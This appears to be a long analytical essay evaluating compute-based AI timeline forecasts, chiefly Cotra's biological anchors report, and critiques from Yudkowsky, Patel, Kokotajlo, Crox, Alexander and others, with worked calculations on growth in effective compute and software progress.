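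One can reply that operations are more closely related to thinking than watts are. A program needs the same number of operations on an old chip as on a new one, but the new chip uses less power. Scaling laws also relate a model's loss to its training FLOP, while no one has found a law relating loss to watts across generations of hardware. So FLOP are probably the better measure for the comparison. But scaling laws hold for one training method at a time, and even the LSTM and the Transformer follow different curves. The brain's method differs from both more than they differ from each other, and nobody has measured its curve.

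Yudkowsky also argues that the brain wastes operations. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives at a glance must take no more than about 100 steps in sequence. A chip can perform a billion steps in sequence. It can also imitate many slow processors working in parallel, which generally can't imitate a fast one. A skilled enough builder could therefore create a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain. This is a good argument, at least for tasks that benefit from long sequences of steps, and Carlsmith also finds the case for lower figures stronger than the case for higher ones. Yudkowsky's further point, that the brain uses half a million times more energy than thermodynamics requires, is weaker. It concerns the energy used to pump ions through cell membranes, which by Yudkowsky's own argument about watts is weak evidence about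 operations.

If Yudkowsky is right about waste, the brain's computing speed is still useful as a generous estimate of the compute needed to run an AI. His argument is a stronger objection to using that speed as a central estimate, and it doesn't settle how much compute training would take.

### How much data people and models need

In June 2026 Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, compared how much people and models have to read or hear. At about 2,000 words an hour, a person takes in some 200 million words by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Patel calls this close to a million-fold difference, which is right for the largest datasets, though the difference is 50,000-fold for 10 trillion tokens. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much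 data, even if all 16 years of the teenager's life count as practice.

If people learn from far less data than models do, the computation a brain performs in a lifetime may be a poor guide to how much compute a model needs for training. Patel considers three ways to explain the gap away.

The first is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining. Patel answers that the genome is far too small to hold a trained network, since it is at most a few gigabytes and frontier models take up terabytes. Evolution may instead have found good settings for learning, such as what the brain should try to predict or achieve. That answers the claim that people are born with the knowledge, but it supports the view that they inherit a much better way to acquire it.

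The second is that people also see, hear and touch. Counting that sensory data would raise the human total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people born blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so most of this extra data can't be essential.

The third is that brains are bigger, and bigger models learn more from each example. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses counts as a parameter, the brain is about 20 times the size of the 5 trillion parameters Patel assumes for a frontier model. Here the scaling law for language models gives a limit. Because of the data term, an infinitely large model would still have about 55% of an optimal run's loss above the floor. If a developer then reduced the data until the loss was back where it started, the fraction of the original data still needed would be

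$$0.55^{\,1/0.28} \approx 0.12$$

So even an infinitely large model would need about an eighth of the data. This is Patel's best argument, because it suggests that people are on a different curve. But it assumes that a law fitted to models of ordinary size holds for infinitely large ones, and that "the same loss" is a fair standard for comparing a model with a person.

A brain also uses more computation per word than a model uses per token in training. Over 18 years, $10^{15}$ FLOP per second comes to about $3 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP for every word a person takes in. Training a model with 5 trillion parameters takes about $3 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP per token, a hundredth as much. Some of the gap in data may therefore exist because the brain uses more computation to learn more from each experience. Developers might do the same if they ran short of data, though Patel's calculation implies that they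 would need something other than a larger model to do it.

A reply titled *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real* accepts Patel's numbers but objects that they measure "the wrong loop", since pretraining happens once and the finished model can then pick up some tasks from a few examples in its prompt. Learning from a prompt may be the fairer comparison with an adult learning something new. But Patel observes that even after pretraining, laboratories pay hundreds of experts to produce examples for each professional skill, whereas an educated person doesn't need 100 teachers to learn another programming language.

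The gap may matter less for business than for forecasting. Patel points out that a company can train a model very wastefully and still profit by spreading the cost over billions of uses. For the anchors, the gap means that a model could match a brain's speed and still need vastly more than a lifetime's training. Cotra's neural network anchors already accounted for this, because their formula extrapolates from the data needs of existing models, so Patel's argument is mainly a problem for the lifetime anchor. If a new method learned as efficiently as people do, the neural network anchors would be far too high.

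### Whether a rough magnitude is enough

Defenders of the anchors can accept all these objections and say that a forecast needs only the right order of magnitude. Carlsmith's main range covers four orders of magnitude, but if effective compute keeps growing 15x a year, that range spans only about three and a half years under the lifetime anchor.

The neural network anchors are more sensitive to the estimate of brain computation. A higher estimate implies a model with more parameters, which also needs more training data, so any error affects the training total twice. Cotra estimates that a tenfold increase in the model's speed raises that total about a hundredfold. Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude therefore becomes eight, which is nearly seven years of growth at 15x a year, or 17 years if growth slowed to 3x. Disagreement over which anchor to use adds further uncertainty.

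The other defence is that the brain is an existence proof. People think, so a physical system can think, and if Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power is about right, a computer with similar power could think too. I find this convincing as an argument about the compute needed to run an AI.

 

The brain is weaker evidence about the compute needed for training. A human lifetime shows that $10^{24}$ FLOP can be enough for a learner that starts with a newborn's brain, which no developer has. Only evolution started from nothing, and its total compute is the highest of the anchors. Cotra gave about a 90% chance that, with 2020 methods, no more compute than the evolution anchor would be needed, and an 80% chance that no more than the long-horizon anchor would be. Those are reasonable judgements about machine learning, but the existence of brains doesn't establish them.

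The anchors make one rough prediction about existing systems. According to Cotra, they imply that the models of 2020 should have been less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which didn't seem obviously wrong. The prediction would be hard to disprove, since nobody has a scale for comparing the capabilities of language models and animals.

### Five hundred lifetimes of computation

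Grok 4's training run, the largest with a public estimate, took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 500 times the unadjusted lifetime figure. If the brain performs $10^{13}$ FLOP per second, the run equaled 50,000 lifetimes of brain computation, and at $10^{17}$ it equaled five. The run fell short of a single lifetime only if the brain performs more than about $5 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP per second. At $10^{21}$, it equaled 1/2,000 of a lifetime.

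On Carlsmith's main range for brain computation, developers have already used more computation in training than a person does in growing up. The resulting models haven't transformed the economy in Cotra's sense, a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate. A lifetime's worth of FLOP apparently isn't enough with the training methods used so far.

Evidence also counts against the adjusted lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave only 5% weight. Cotra stated the requirements in FLOP used with 2020 software. If software improved 3x a year over the five years between the report and Grok 4, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about $10^{29}$ of those FLOP, ten times the higher of Cotra's two medians for this anchor. This does not refute the anchor, because its distribution has a long upper tail and economic effects can lag years behind a capable model.

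Training runs have passed $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimate for a human lifetime, without producing a human-level mind, but the comparison doesn't show why. Byrnes would say that the compute is sufficient and the right algorithm is missing. Someone who thinks evolution did most of the optimization would say that the lifetime figure leaves out most of the compute, and Yudkowsky would say that the two numbers were never closely related. All three expected this result, so it doesn't favor any one of their explanations.

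The short-horizon anchor can also be tested soon. Its median is $10^{31}$ FLOP, about 80 times the size of Grok 4's training run when both are measured in 2020 FLOP. If the largest runs grow 15x a year, they would reach that median about 20 months after Grok 4, in early 2027.

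## Whether a very wide range of compute requirements tells us anything

The highest anchor in Bio Anchors is ten orders of magnitude above the short-horizon anchor, which is one of the lowest. Critics object that when the estimates of required compute range this widely, it hardly matters how well anyone measures the supply. A forecaster who knew the exact effective compute of every training run for the next decade still couldn't say when transformative AI would arrive without knowing how much compute it requires.

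### Twenty-two orders of magnitude

In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra said that the model's estimate of the compute needed to train a transformative AI "spans about 22 orders of magnitude". She thought this uncertainty was larger than any adjustment for what the model leaves out.

The spread comes from a weighted mix of the six anchors, with a median of about $10^{35}$ FLOP using 2020 software. The three anchors that require the least compute get 35% of the weight, and 10% goes to requirements above the evolution anchor. Cotra treated that 10% as no transformative AI this century, and thought 25% would also be defensible. Cotra gave an 80% chance to the long-horizon anchor or one requiring less compute, but could see how someone might lower that to one in three.

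Combining the anchors differently would give a much narrower range. *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, a forum discussion of a review by the economist David Roodman, mentions the standard Bayesian method for combining two estimates of the same quantity, which averages them and gives more weight to the more precise one. Suppose one anchor puts the requirement at $10^{31}$ FLOP and another at $10^{38}$, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. A half-and-half mixture has a standard deviation of 4.6 orders, compared with 2.1 for the Bayesian combination. But the Bayesian method treats the anchors as independent measurements that should roughly agree. Cotra's anchors are rival theories, and several of them share the same estimate of the brain's speed, so the mixture seems the better choice.

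### From orders of magnitude to years

If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, the time it takes to cross one order of magnitude is

$$\frac{1}{\log_{10} g} \text{ years}$$

A cautious forecaster might assume that training compute grows 3.6x a year instead of the recent 5x. Training compute would then take 1.8 years to grow tenfold. If software also improves about 3x a year, effective compute grows 10.7x a year, so it takes just under a year to grow tenfold.

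Cotra's own growth rates were much lower. According to Epoch AI, Cotra assumed that after 2025 spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half, and software efficiency would double every two to three. Together, these rates imply that effective compute would grow about 2.5x a year.

| Growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Years for 12 orders | Years for 22 orders |
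|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x a year (Cotra, after 2025) | 2.6 | 31 | 56 |
| 3.6x a year | 1.8 | 22 | 40 |
| 10.7x a year | 1.0 | 12 | 21 |
| 15x a year (recent trend) | 0.9 | 10 | 19 |

The critics are right that the uncertainty lies mainly in how much compute is required. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a factor-of-two error in the estimate of today's compute moves the forecast date by three months, while a requirement that could fall anywhere within 22 orders of magnitude leaves a range of 19 years.

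The table also assumes that growth never slows. Suppose effective compute grows 15x a year for four years and 2.5x a year after that. The first four years cover 4.7 orders of magnitude of a 12-order range, and the other 7.3 take almost 19 more years, so the whole range takes 23 years instead of 10. In METR's simple model, growth in physical compute falls from 2.6x a year before 2029 to 1.25x a year in 2058. At the 2058 rate, effective compute would take more than ten years to grow by an order of magnitude without better software.

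A slowdown therefore spreads out the later dates in a forecast the most. An AI Futures Project forecaster gave this as a reason why new evidence might make the group *less* certain about when an Automated Coder would arrive. If the evidence pointed to a later date, compute and staff would be growing more slowly by then, so the same uncertainty about the requirement would cover more years. Cotra's dates are also more spread out at the late end, with a 10% chance by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052, and a 90% chance only after 2100.

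### Fast growth through a wide range

Defenders reply that not knowing the requirement is different from expecting it to be far away. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to fall in each of the next 22 orders of magnitude. At 15x a year, developers would cross 11.8 of them within a decade, so they would have a 53% chance of reaching the requirement. At Cotra's 2.5x a year, the chance is still 18%. Someone who claims to know almost nothing about the requirement therefore has no grounds to dismiss the possibility that developers will reach it in the next ten years.

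These percentages depend on where the distribution ends, and a flat distribution has no natural end. If it covered 40 orders of magnitude instead of 22, the 53% would fall to 29%. The choice of scale matters even more. A distribution that was flat in FLOP rather than in orders of magnitude would put 90% of its probability in the highest order and almost none in the coming decade. That would be a strange way to express ignorance about a quantity that might be $10^{28}$ or $10^{41}$, but it shows that spreading probability evenly across orders of magnitude is an assumption.

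Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, tried to replace the assumption with an argument. He asked whether somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020 if every computer had magically become a trillion times (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs) faster in 2016, with memory and bandwidth to match. Projects that actually used $10^{23}$ FLOP, such as DeepMind's StarCraft player AlphaStar, could then have used $10^{35}$.

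Kokotajlo proposed five projects for this budget:

- **OmegaStar** is an AlphaStar the size of a human brain, trained on most of the 30,000 games in the Steam online store and on the text of the internet.
- **Amp(GPT-7)** starts with a language model of $10^{17}$ parameters. Thousands of large teams of copies divide up tasks among themselves, and the developer repeatedly selects the teams that do best.
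- **Crystal Nights** reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra's evolution anchor is $10^{41}$ FLOP, so the designers would have to be a million times more efficient than nature, for instance by breeding for intelligence directly.
- **Skunkworks** designs machines by testing huge numbers of variations in detailed simulations.
- **Neuromorph** simulates a roughly scanned brain for a year, at about $10^{25}$ FLOP, and searches through ten billion variants for one that learns.

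Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that something in this scenario would be transformative. He reads Cotra's distribution as implying only about 50%, since its median is around $10^{35}$. Raising that 50% to 80% would bring Cotra's median date forward by about ten years, to 2040.

The thought experiment makes the disagreement more concrete, because a sceptic has to say why all five projects would fail. But nobody can check whether ten billion simulated brains would be more than enough or far too few. The projects also use most of the budget, so they are evidence about what $10^{35}$ FLOP could achieve, not $10^{30}$. A reader convinced by Kokotajlo could put all the extra probability just below $10^{35}$, which would hardly change their estimate of the chance of transformative AI in the next few years.

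Faster growth has made the dispute less important for forecasting dates. Effective compute takes about ten years to grow by four orders of magnitude at 2.5x a year, but only a little over three years at 15x a year. At the faster rate, training runs equivalent to $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2020 software would arrive around the middle of 2030.

### Learning from levels already passed

When training runs pass a level of compute without producing transformative AI, a forecaster can rule out some of the lower requirements. To account for the levels already affordable in 2020, Cotra set the probability of requirements below $10^{23}$ FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, to zero and left the probability of those above $10^{27}$ unchanged. Between these levels, the reduction shrank evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a requirement of $10^{25}$ kept half its probability.

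This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's distribution, 10% of the short-horizon anchor's and less than 5% of each of the others. Cotra chose $10^{27}$ by judgement, reasoning that AlphaStar's training had cost only about a million dollars and that companies would have spent far more if they had expected large profits. The cut made little difference to the combined distribution, because most of the weight was on anchors that require more compute, but the probability of early dates depends on the low end.

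How a forecaster should update as more levels pass without success depends on how likely it seemed at the start that compute would be enough at all. Suppose a forecaster spreads 90% of the probability evenly over the next 22 orders of magnitude and keeps 10% for the possibility that nothing in the range will work. The chance that the requirement falls in the first order is 4%. After 11 orders without success, the chance that it falls in the next one has risen to 7%. But the chance that nothing in the range will work has also risen, from 10% to 18%, and after 20 orders it would be 55%.

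A sceptic who starts with a 50% chance that no amount of compute in the range will work raises it to 67% after failures across the first 11 orders of magnitude. The sceptic's chance that the next order will work rises only from 2% to 3%. The same failures can therefore make the defender expect success soon and make the sceptic more confident that an idea is missing. Their views won't converge unless the AI actually arrives.

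Passing a level of compute also rules it out as the requirement only if somebody used that much compute in a way that could have worked. A laboratory that uses $10^{27}$ FLOP on predicting text hasn't tested what the same compute would achieve in training on year-long projects. The evidence against each level is therefore weaker than ruling it out completely would imply.

### Replacing the anchors with a curve

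The AI Futures Project hoped to narrow the range by setting the requirement from the trend in time horizons. Its model still needs a judgement about the shape of the curve, which it expresses as a "doubling difficulty growth factor". This is the effective compute that one doubling of the time horizon takes, divided by what the previous doubling took. If the first doubling takes $s$ orders of magnitude and the factor is $d$, then $n$ doublings take

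$$s\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}) = s\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

With $d = 1$, every doubling takes the same amount, so $n$ doublings take $ns$ in total. With $d$ below 1, each doubling takes less than the one before, and the horizon becomes infinite at a finite level of compute, $s/(1-d)$.

Suppose again that an Automated Coder needs 12 more doublings, the first doubling takes seven months, and effective compute grows 15x a year, so $s$ is about 0.69.

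| Factor $d$ | Orders of magnitude required | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 1.0 | 8.2 | 7.0 |
| 1.1 | 14.7 | 12.5 |

A modest disagreement about $d$ is enough to recreate a range of more than eleven orders of magnitude. METR found that changing $d$ alone in the full model could move the date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR suspects time horizons are too poorly defined for anyone to determine $d$.

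If $d$ is 0.9, the sixth doubling takes 59% as much effective compute as the first. More data would help, but the same pattern could also appear because reinforcement learning arrived partway through, or because the test's longer tasks are easier for AI than their length suggests.

The forecaster also has to choose the target and the tasks. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo lowered the horizon required for an Automated Coder, at 80% reliability, from three years to one in early 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimated rate of one doubling every four months. The choice of tasks makes a bigger difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the time horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks,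 a gap of more than four doublings. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half to a third of that on METR's tasks.

The newer method has narrowed the early part of the forecast more than the late part. Lifland's forecast in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* had a 10% chance of automating coding by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The first two dates are five years apart, compared with 21 in Cotra's forecast. The range from 10% to 90% still covers more than half a century, even though automating coding is a narrower goal than transforming the economy.

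METR's simpler model directly estimates how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, without using time horizons. It has eight parameters instead of 33, but its range of compute requirements is still wide. METR assumes that AI could do 25–50% of AI research tasks at the start of 2026, and that going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. With these assumptions, the model's curve reaches 99% at 3 to 10 orders of magnitude more effective compute than was available in January 2026.

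Even so, the median date is 2032. Slow automation alone pushes it into 2036 only if automation takes more than 37 times as much effective compute, and a date after 2036 would require both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns to software research. The dates stay close together because software efficiency initially grows 5x a year, then faster as AI does more of the research. METR excludes the case in which progress stalls, so the narrow range of dates depends on growth continuing.

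The AI Futures Project was somewhat encouraged in August that time horizons, revenue and coding uplift gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for all three. They admitted in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before choosing uplift parameters. Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 was too confident and lowered it to 60%. When a commenter pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts hadn't converged as evidence came in, Lifland called this "somewhat concerning".

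### Uses that don't need a precise requirement

Some conclusions hold over most of the range. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky used Cotra's work to decide which probabilities were reasonable. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 (though he could sympathise with anything from 25% to 75%) and two in three by 2100. Such broad limits are little help in choosing a year, but they count against being sure that transformative AI is imminent or that it is impossible this century.

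Comparing developers doesn't require an estimate of the compute requirement. If two developers each increase their effective compute 15x a year and one has ten times as much as the other, the leader is about ten months ahead, whatever the requirement is. This does assume that effective compute is a good measure of capability.

The effect of a slowdown is also easier to predict than the date. If growth fell from 15x a year to 3.6x, the remaining wait would be 2.1 times as long, whether the requirement was three or twelve orders of magnitude away. With a flat distribution, the chance of reaching the requirement in the following year would fall by about half. The AI Futures Project now simulates the leading model's training run explicitly, partly to predict what would happen if governments limited the compute available for AI development. Forecasters can also look for an unplanned slowdown in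 chip sales, where growth has fallen since 2023.

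## What the record of compute-based forecasts shows

Six years after Cotra published Bio Anchors, forecasters can compare the growth she projected with the growth that followed. It is too early to check the date she forecast, as it is for nearly every date this method has produced.

### Arrival dates since 1988

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* traces the method back to Moravec, to the inventor Ray Kurzweil and to Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. All three based their forecasts on how many operations per second a brain performs.

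| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Predicted arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 1988 | 2010 |
| Moravec | 1999 | 2040 |
| Kurzweil | about 2000 | late 2020s |
| Legg | about 2000 | late 2020s |
| Cotra | 2020 | about 2050 |
| Cotra | 2022 | about 2040 |
| Davidson | 2023 | about 2040 |

The forecasts have different targets, ranging from human-level AI to AI that could do all economically valuable work. The only forecast date that has passed is 2010, the date attributed to Moravec for human-level AI. Human-level AI didn't arrive that year, but Christiano disputes that Moravec meant a date that early.

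The AI Futures Project still thinks the method has a "surprisingly good track record", because the dates from Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg seem to hold up better than those their contemporaries would probably have given. But this judgment rests only on the dates being close to what forecasters expect today, and many of those forecasters also start from compute. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates can be checked against events within about three years.

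Cotra's 2022 revision gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 50% by 2040. She attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion rather than to events. Forecasts made by other methods have also changed. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer in one year, to 2047.

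### Predicted and measured growth

Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026). He relied on John Crox's 2025 report card for Davidson's model, much of which also applies to Cotra's. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow 3.6x a year. According to Epoch AI's figures, it grew 10.7x a year, with 3.6x from training compute (coincidentally the same number) and 3.0x from software.

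The forecasters came close on how fast spending would rise and computation would get cheaper, so they more or less predicted the boom in data centres. They ignored the length of training runs, which Epoch AI finds has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Their biggest error was in software, which they expected to improve by about 30% a year when it actually improved by about 200%.

If the forecasters expected 3.6x growth a year in total and 1.3x from software, they expected about 2.8x from training compute. Software then accounts for about three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale, and longer training runs could explain the rest. But Epoch AI's newer figure for growth in training compute is 5x a year. On that figure, effective compute grew 15x a year and software accounts for just under 60% of the error, so the forecasters did worse on hardware than Alexander's account suggests.

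Training runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. If they don't compensate with more chips, growth in training compute will fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x.

### Why Cotra's software figure was low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research" into software trends and spent less time on them than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also used Christiano's summary of older work by Katja Grace on six other kinds of problem, where halving took between 13 and 36 months.

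Cotra chose slower rates than Hernandez and Brown had measured, with the compute requirement halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor. She doubted that progress on easily measured benchmarks would carry over to a transformative model, and she thought such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She expected some readers to prefer rates faster than the measured ones.

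Halving every 16 months amounts to 1.7x a year. Cotra lowered this to about 1.3x, which explains a little under a third of the gap between her figure and 3x. The rest is the gap between the study's own 1.7x and 3x. Alexander argues that matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and that researchers make faster progress on hard tasks, such as advancing the state of the art.

Cotra also limited total software improvement to a factor of 100 for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, rising to 100,000 for the evolution anchor. At 3x a year, software would have passed the hundredfold limit in 2024, so anyone who corrects her rate also has to raise her limits.

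### How Crox reached 2030

When Crox updated Davidson's model, the date for full automation moved from 2040 to about 2030. Crox had made two changes, though Alexander credits Epoch AI's growth figures for the shift. Faster growth alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also lowered the compute requirement from $10^{36}$ FLOP to $2 \times 10^{32}$, because Crox judged that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. That change alone moved the date to 2032, and both together moved it to late 2028. Crox then worked out three scenarios, with dates of 2026, 2027–28 and 2035, which average about 2030.

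About half of the correction therefore came from a judgement about what AI could already do, which Crox admitted was hard to base on data. Better growth figures alone would not have moved Davidson's forecast to 2030.

A simpler calculation shows how much depends on the software rate. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP to train, and Cotra's median requirement was about $10^{35}$ FLOP with 2020 software, which is twelve orders of magnitude more. If training compute grows 3.6x a year and software improves by a factor of $s$, supply meets the requirement in the year

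$$2020 + \frac{12}{\log_{10}(3.6\,s)}$$

| Software progress per year | Growth in effective compute | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Cotra and Davidson) | 4.7x | 2038 |
| 1.5x (half of Crox's figure) | 5.4x | 2036 |
| 3x (Crox) | 10.8x | 2032 |
| 6x (double Crox's figure) | 21.6x | 2029 |
| 10x (Anson Ho's best guess) | 36x | 2028 |

Halving the 3x figure delays the date by almost five years, and doubling it brings the date forward by less than three. If Whitfill's first-pass correction for selection bias were right, software would be improving by only about 12% a year and the date would be 2040, the same as in Davidson's original forecast.

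Cotra's own median was later than any of these because she expected growth to slow. Growth of 3.6x a year for five years, then 2.5x a year, gives 2048, close to the date she published.

### One wrong parameter

Alexander thinks the structure of Bio Anchors held up, because AI did improve mainly through developers using more compute, and better software did act like a multiplier on it. He argues that correcting only the rate of software progress would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to what people now expect. Her choice of anchors hardly mattered, since the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. The medium-horizon anchor alone has a median of $3 \times 10^{34}$ FLOP, half an order of magnitude below the median for all the anchors combined. With growth of 10.7x a year, that is a difference of six months. Alexander admits that this may have been luck.

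He also says METR's results have ruled out the short-horizon anchor, because AI can already do tasks that take people much longer than seconds. He confuses METR's time horizon, which is about how long tasks take people, with Cotra's horizon, which is about how long feedback takes during training. It's also too early to reject the anchor, because developers haven't yet reached its median of $10^{31}$ FLOP.

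Critics can reply that the parameter that was wrong, the rate of software progress, was the one this method measures worst. Forecasters can count chips and dollars, but they infer software progress from results, and the 3x that Crox used is one of the disputed estimates. Replacing 1.3x with 3x is probably an improvement, but it doesn't show that anyone can now measure the rate well enough to choose between 2028 and 2036.

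Kokotajlo has recalled that he went through Cotra's spreadsheet at the time, changed the parameters he disagreed with, and got a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky asked why people using the method didn't admit that their intuitions came first, if it could equally well give 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

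Kokotajlo could see from the spreadsheet exactly which assumptions he and Cotra disagreed about, which he couldn't have seen from a date alone. But neither of them could work out from it whose assumptions were right, and one of those assumptions, the rate of software progress, was not a figure they could look up.

### What critics had said beforehand

The writer nostalgebraist argued that Bio Anchors was mostly a complicated way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. In passing, nostalgebraist warned that the software forecast relied on a single paper about image classifiers, and complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". Alexander thinks the main argument was mistaken, since AI seems likely to arrive before Moore's law ends, but that nostalgebraist identified the largest error in the warning about software.

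In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn said that Cotra's software rate was too low. His best guess was that efficiency doubles every 1.3 to 1.6 years, or grows 1.5x to 1.7x a year. This was a correction in the right direction, but about half the 3x that Crox later used. His adapted model had a median of 2036, his more aggressive version 2032, and his personal forecast 2041, compared with 2052 for Cotra. These dates don't isolate the effect of his software rate, because he also lowered the estimate of how much computation an AI needs compared with a brain and weighted the anchors differently.

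Hobbhahn made one correction in the wrong direction, predicting that hardware would improve more slowly than Cotra expected. He withdrew the prediction in 2023, saying he had overlooked the gains from lower-precision arithmetic and from chip circuits built for AI.

He also called the model overconfident because Cotra used single values for growth rates that she couldn't know precisely. Matthew Barnett had made the same criticism in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, but thought that correcting the report would make the forecast later as well as less certain. Barnett gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic and suggested similar caution about software. Hardware has since improved faster than either of them expected.

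A commenter pointed out to Barnett that adding uncertainty also makes early dates more likely. The same point applies to Bio Anchors. According to Alexander, Cotra gave less than a 10% chance to AI arriving as early as today's median forecasts. If she had allowed for a range of software improvement, such as 1.2x to 4x a year, that chance would have been higher, and readers would have seen how much the date depended on a rate she had barely researched.

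Yudkowsky's record is mixed. He expected a new paradigm to make Cotra's calculation irrelevant, but Alexander saw no such shift as of February 2026. Reasoning models come closest, but on Ho and Berg's central estimate, the gain from them equaled only about one year's growth in effective compute. Yudkowsky's guess about where the GPT design would stop improving remains untested.

Yudkowsky's expectation that AI would arrive well before 2050 now looks much better, though it hasn't come true yet. He had reasoned that if deep learning wouldn't succeed until the 2050s, somebody would probably find another method sooner. Alexander gives him credit because forecasters now expect an early date too, but their reason is deep learning's fast progress, not the discovery of another method.

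### Correcting a forecast afterwards

Unlike Cotra, Crox could use five years of measurements and knew what the AI systems of 2024 could do. Crox's calculation shows that Cotra's method gives an earlier date with newer inputs, but not that a forecaster could have chosen those inputs in 2020.

Someone who corrects an old forecast knows which answers now look plausible. Alexander observes that 2030 "matches the current vibes". If the corrected model had given 2060, a reviewer might well have kept looking for mistakes. The 2030 date is also a forecast rather than an outcome, so matching it can't show that the model was accurate.

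Crox's three scenarios are better evidence because they came out in early 2025, before the events they describe. In the aggressive scenario, AI can automate every task by the end of 2026. That is almost certainly wrong, since people still steer or contribute to most code changes at Google DeepMind, but the other two scenarios could still prove correct.

Newer models don't have much of a record yet either. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project pushed back its date for automated coding by three to five years, and explained in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence. It then moved its forecasts earlier during 2026. Sarma and colleagues say the field lacks resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods, and want independent reviewers to compare influential models' predictions with outcomes as they come in.

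Cotra's 2020 forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2030. If it arrives around 2050, her median will look very accurate even though she greatly underestimated the growth in effective compute, because AI will also have needed far more of it than she thought.
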